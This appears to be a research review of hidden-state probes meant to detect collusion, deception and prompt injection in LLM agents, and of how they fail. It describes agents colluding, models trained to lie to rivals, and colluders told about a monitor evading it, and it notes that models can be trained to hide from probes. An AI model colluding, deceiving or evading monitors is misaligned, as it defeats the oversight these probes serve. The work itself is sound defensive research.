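Adding refusers to the honest training examples produced a stricter probe, which separated the two groups perfectly. However, the probe could have identified the refusers by the extra sentence in their prompts. To test this, the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and reran the model on the same public messages. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In repeats with a code-review task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may come from giving the probe unfamiliar inputs, but the instruction evidently supplied most of the signal.

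To isolate the decision to collude, the researchers gave agents identical prompts and let each one choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices separated agents that joined from those that refused in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. Its AUROC between colluders and instructed refusers was 0.73 when the instruction was absent. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught at most 45% of collusion attempts, compared with 86% for the stricter probe, and more training examples did not improve its performance.

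The stricter probe can detect a collusive goal even without an instruction in the prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned the goal into some agents' weights instead, the probe separated them from agents fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. At its old threshold, though, it also flagged 21% of the honest runs. Erasing the probe's direction from colluders' hidden states cut their success rate from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not lower it. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that such probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused.

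Detecting an instruction is still useful when the operator cannot see it, for example because an attacker hid it in a document. But a probe that responds to the instruction alone would also flag an agent that read the instruction and ignored it.

### Labels that agree on all the training data

If every instructed agent in the training data colludes, "instructed" and "colluding" are the same label, and more data of this kind cannot separate them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

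With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe trained on allies to detect either one is the same probe. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's two scores on rivals must add up to one:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. A truth probe trained only on trials with allies then scored 0.006 on trials with rivals, ranking them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the truth was still available in them. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show exactly why the first one failed.

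Refitting a probe can also change what it measures. Under one set of instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe fitted under different instructions scored 0.986. Both scored perfectly on new ally trials. Recalibrating a saboteur detector on 20 examples might carry a similar risk if an accidental feature separates saboteurs from honest agents in those examples.

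### A weak collusion signal in Llama-3.1-8B

In a small preliminary experiment, researchers tried to detect collusion in Llama-3.1-8B using 200 paired prompts from the Core part of NARCBench. The prompts in each pair had the same scenario, committee and response format, but one told the model to collude and the other told it to act honestly. They trained a separate linear probe on the final token's hidden state at each of nine layers.

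The first evaluation used stratified cross-validation, which splits the examples into parts with the same class balance and tests a probe on each part after training it on the others. Prompts from one scenario can therefore appear in both the training and test data. AUROC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.66. When whole scenarios were held out, AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.60 at seven layers and about 0.62 at the other two.

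The drop is too small to show that the probe relied on familiar scenarios. Each scenario has four prompts, so its AUROC can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The average over 50 scenarios has a standard error of about 0.05, and at seven of the nine layers it is within two standard errors of chance. The two methods also average differently, because one ranks all 200 prompts together and the other ranks four at a time.

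The probabilities were no more useful than the rankings. Their mean squared error was between 0.25 and 0.30, and a probe that always output 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25.

Holding out whole groups mattered much more in *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which studies probes for malicious prompts. With random splits of 29 datasets, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time, five probe designs had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts, the linear probe caught 38.9% of the malicious ones at the same false-alarm rate.

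### Why other collusion probes did better

Rose and colleagues got much stronger results on Core with models of 20 to 70 billion parameters. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, only the collusion instructions named the option to push, so a classifier based on word frequencies clearly separated the two kinds of instruction. The probe largely missed this easy cue. If it had scored 1.00, it might have detected only this wording.

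Model size alone is a poor explanation. Jayabahu recovered the stated bit perfectly from Llama-3.1-8B. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) separated honest from deceptive instructions with an AUROC of 0.999 in a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A plan to manipulate a committee is more complex than the stated bit or these instructions, so size may still contribute.

The choice of layer probably matters little, since the nine layers scored within about 0.05 of each other under cross-validation. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B with different settings. The layer explained 2.7% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used for training explained 70.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 5.8% and 71.0%.

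Some of the agents labelled as colluders may have behaved honestly, but a probe may still detect their instructions. In Kumar's data, the models correctly answered 29–41% of the questions they were told to answer falsely. For the four-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.999 on these cases and 0.998 on actual lies.

The most likely explanation is the design of the preliminary experiment, which used a hard-coded final answer, whereas Rose and colleagues took hidden states from messages the agents wrote. The small number of examples is less likely to be decisive, because Rose and colleagues also had few examples from Core. Nobody has varied these features one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters have since redesigned the test so the model writes every response.

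### A banner mistaken for an attack

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) traced a probe's nearly perfect score to a surface feature in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads. Their agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replayed 80 recorded web tasks. At one step of each task, they drew a banner with a malicious instruction on the screenshot. A linear probe separated these steps from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

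They then drew other banners on the same screenshots, in the same position and colour, and scored them with the same probe:

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe responded as strongly to a scrambled banner as to a malicious one, so it seems to have learned mainly to recognise text laid over a page. It may also be somewhat sensitive to meaning, since the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs, but the test used only five different harmless instructions. With 20 test tasks, the 95% interval for the scrambled banner runs from 0.33 to 0.65, so the probe's responses to the scrambled and malicious banners could also differ moderately.

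When the researchers put the instructions into page text or tool results instead, the probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. A logistic regression scored 1.000 in both cases using four numbers: the step, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and the change in prompt length from the clean version. That change is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so it is enough to separate them. An operator couldn't use this baseline as a detector because they would have no clean version for comparison, but it shows that a classifier can solve this test without any information about what the added text means.

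Sabotage does not involve an on-screen banner, and the labels in this study do not show whether the agent obeyed the injected instruction. But the problem of extra text also applies to saboteurs. Their private instructions are text that honest agents usually lack, so a probe may detect that text instead of intent. To control for this, researchers can give honest agents a harmless private note in the same format. Mohsin and Rahman included such agents, and the NARCBench-style probe barely separated them from colluders (AUROC 0.60).

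A baseline using message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size scored 0.883 at separating colluders from ordinary agents, but only 0.542 at separating colluders from refusers. A length baseline is equally useful for testing detectors that read the agents' messages.

Prompt layout can also affect what a probe detects. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes meant to show whether Llama-3.1-8B recognises that it is being tested may instead respond to the format of benchmark questions.

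### What three typos do to a probe

Even when a probe detects something relevant, small changes to the text can disrupt it. David and colleagues tested a linear probe that reads the last token of a user's message to Llama-3.1-8B and predicts whether the message is malicious. They added about three common typing errors to each message, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a full stop instead of a question mark.

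| | Clean messages | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |

On messages with typos, AUROC hardly changed, but recall at the stricter threshold fell by 12 percentage points. Resetting the threshold does not solve this, because catching about 97% of the malicious messages would mean false alarms on 5% of harmless ones instead of 1%.

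A typo rotates the hidden state at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect on later tokens fades to less than 15% of this within about ten tokens. A probe on the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end of the message. Averaging over the last 16 tokens reduced the loss to 0.9 points, and a probe that weighted all the tokens by learned importance lost 0.5 points. A more complex classifier on the last token alone did not help, as a small neural network lost 12.5 points.

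Reading more tokens helps less when typos occur throughout the message. With a typo in every second word, the weighted probe lost 3.8 points, the last-token probe lost 6.9, and a neural network that averaged evenly over the whole message lost 16.8.

The researchers also tried two remedies that keep a single reading position. Training the probe on messages with typos reduced the original 12-point loss to 3.7 points. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and retraining the probe to read the end of that text, reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

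Agents seldom make typos, but their writing style varies. Kumar found that deception probes trained on ordinary answers failed when the model wrote like a pirate, a poet or a robot. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on four other styles to about 0.98.

### Probes trained without attacks

In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026), the probes learn only from runs without attacks. They predict whether an agent's next tool call will be wrong. The researchers compared them with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the tokens of the call. The probes did worst under an attack called system override:

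| AUROC | Probe, no attack | Probe, override | Entropy, no attack | Entropy, override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.718 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.575 | 0.799 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.431 | 0.736 | 0.758 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe ranked wrong calls below correct ones more often than not. But under two other attacks, prompt injection and poisoned tools, the probes did about as well as without an attack. Only six of the 72 comparisons between the probes and simpler measures were statistically significant, all for Qwen2.5-14B under system override.

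These probes detect mistakes, so they would miss a saboteur that calls its tools correctly. The result is still a reason to test a saboteur probe under attack before relying on it, and to compare it with a simple measure such as entropy.

The agents in that test were not trying to evade the probes. When Mohsin and Rahman told colluders about the monitor and asked them to evade it, recall at a fixed threshold fell from 87% to 55%, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Research reviewed by Kumar shows that developers can also train models to hide from activation monitors.
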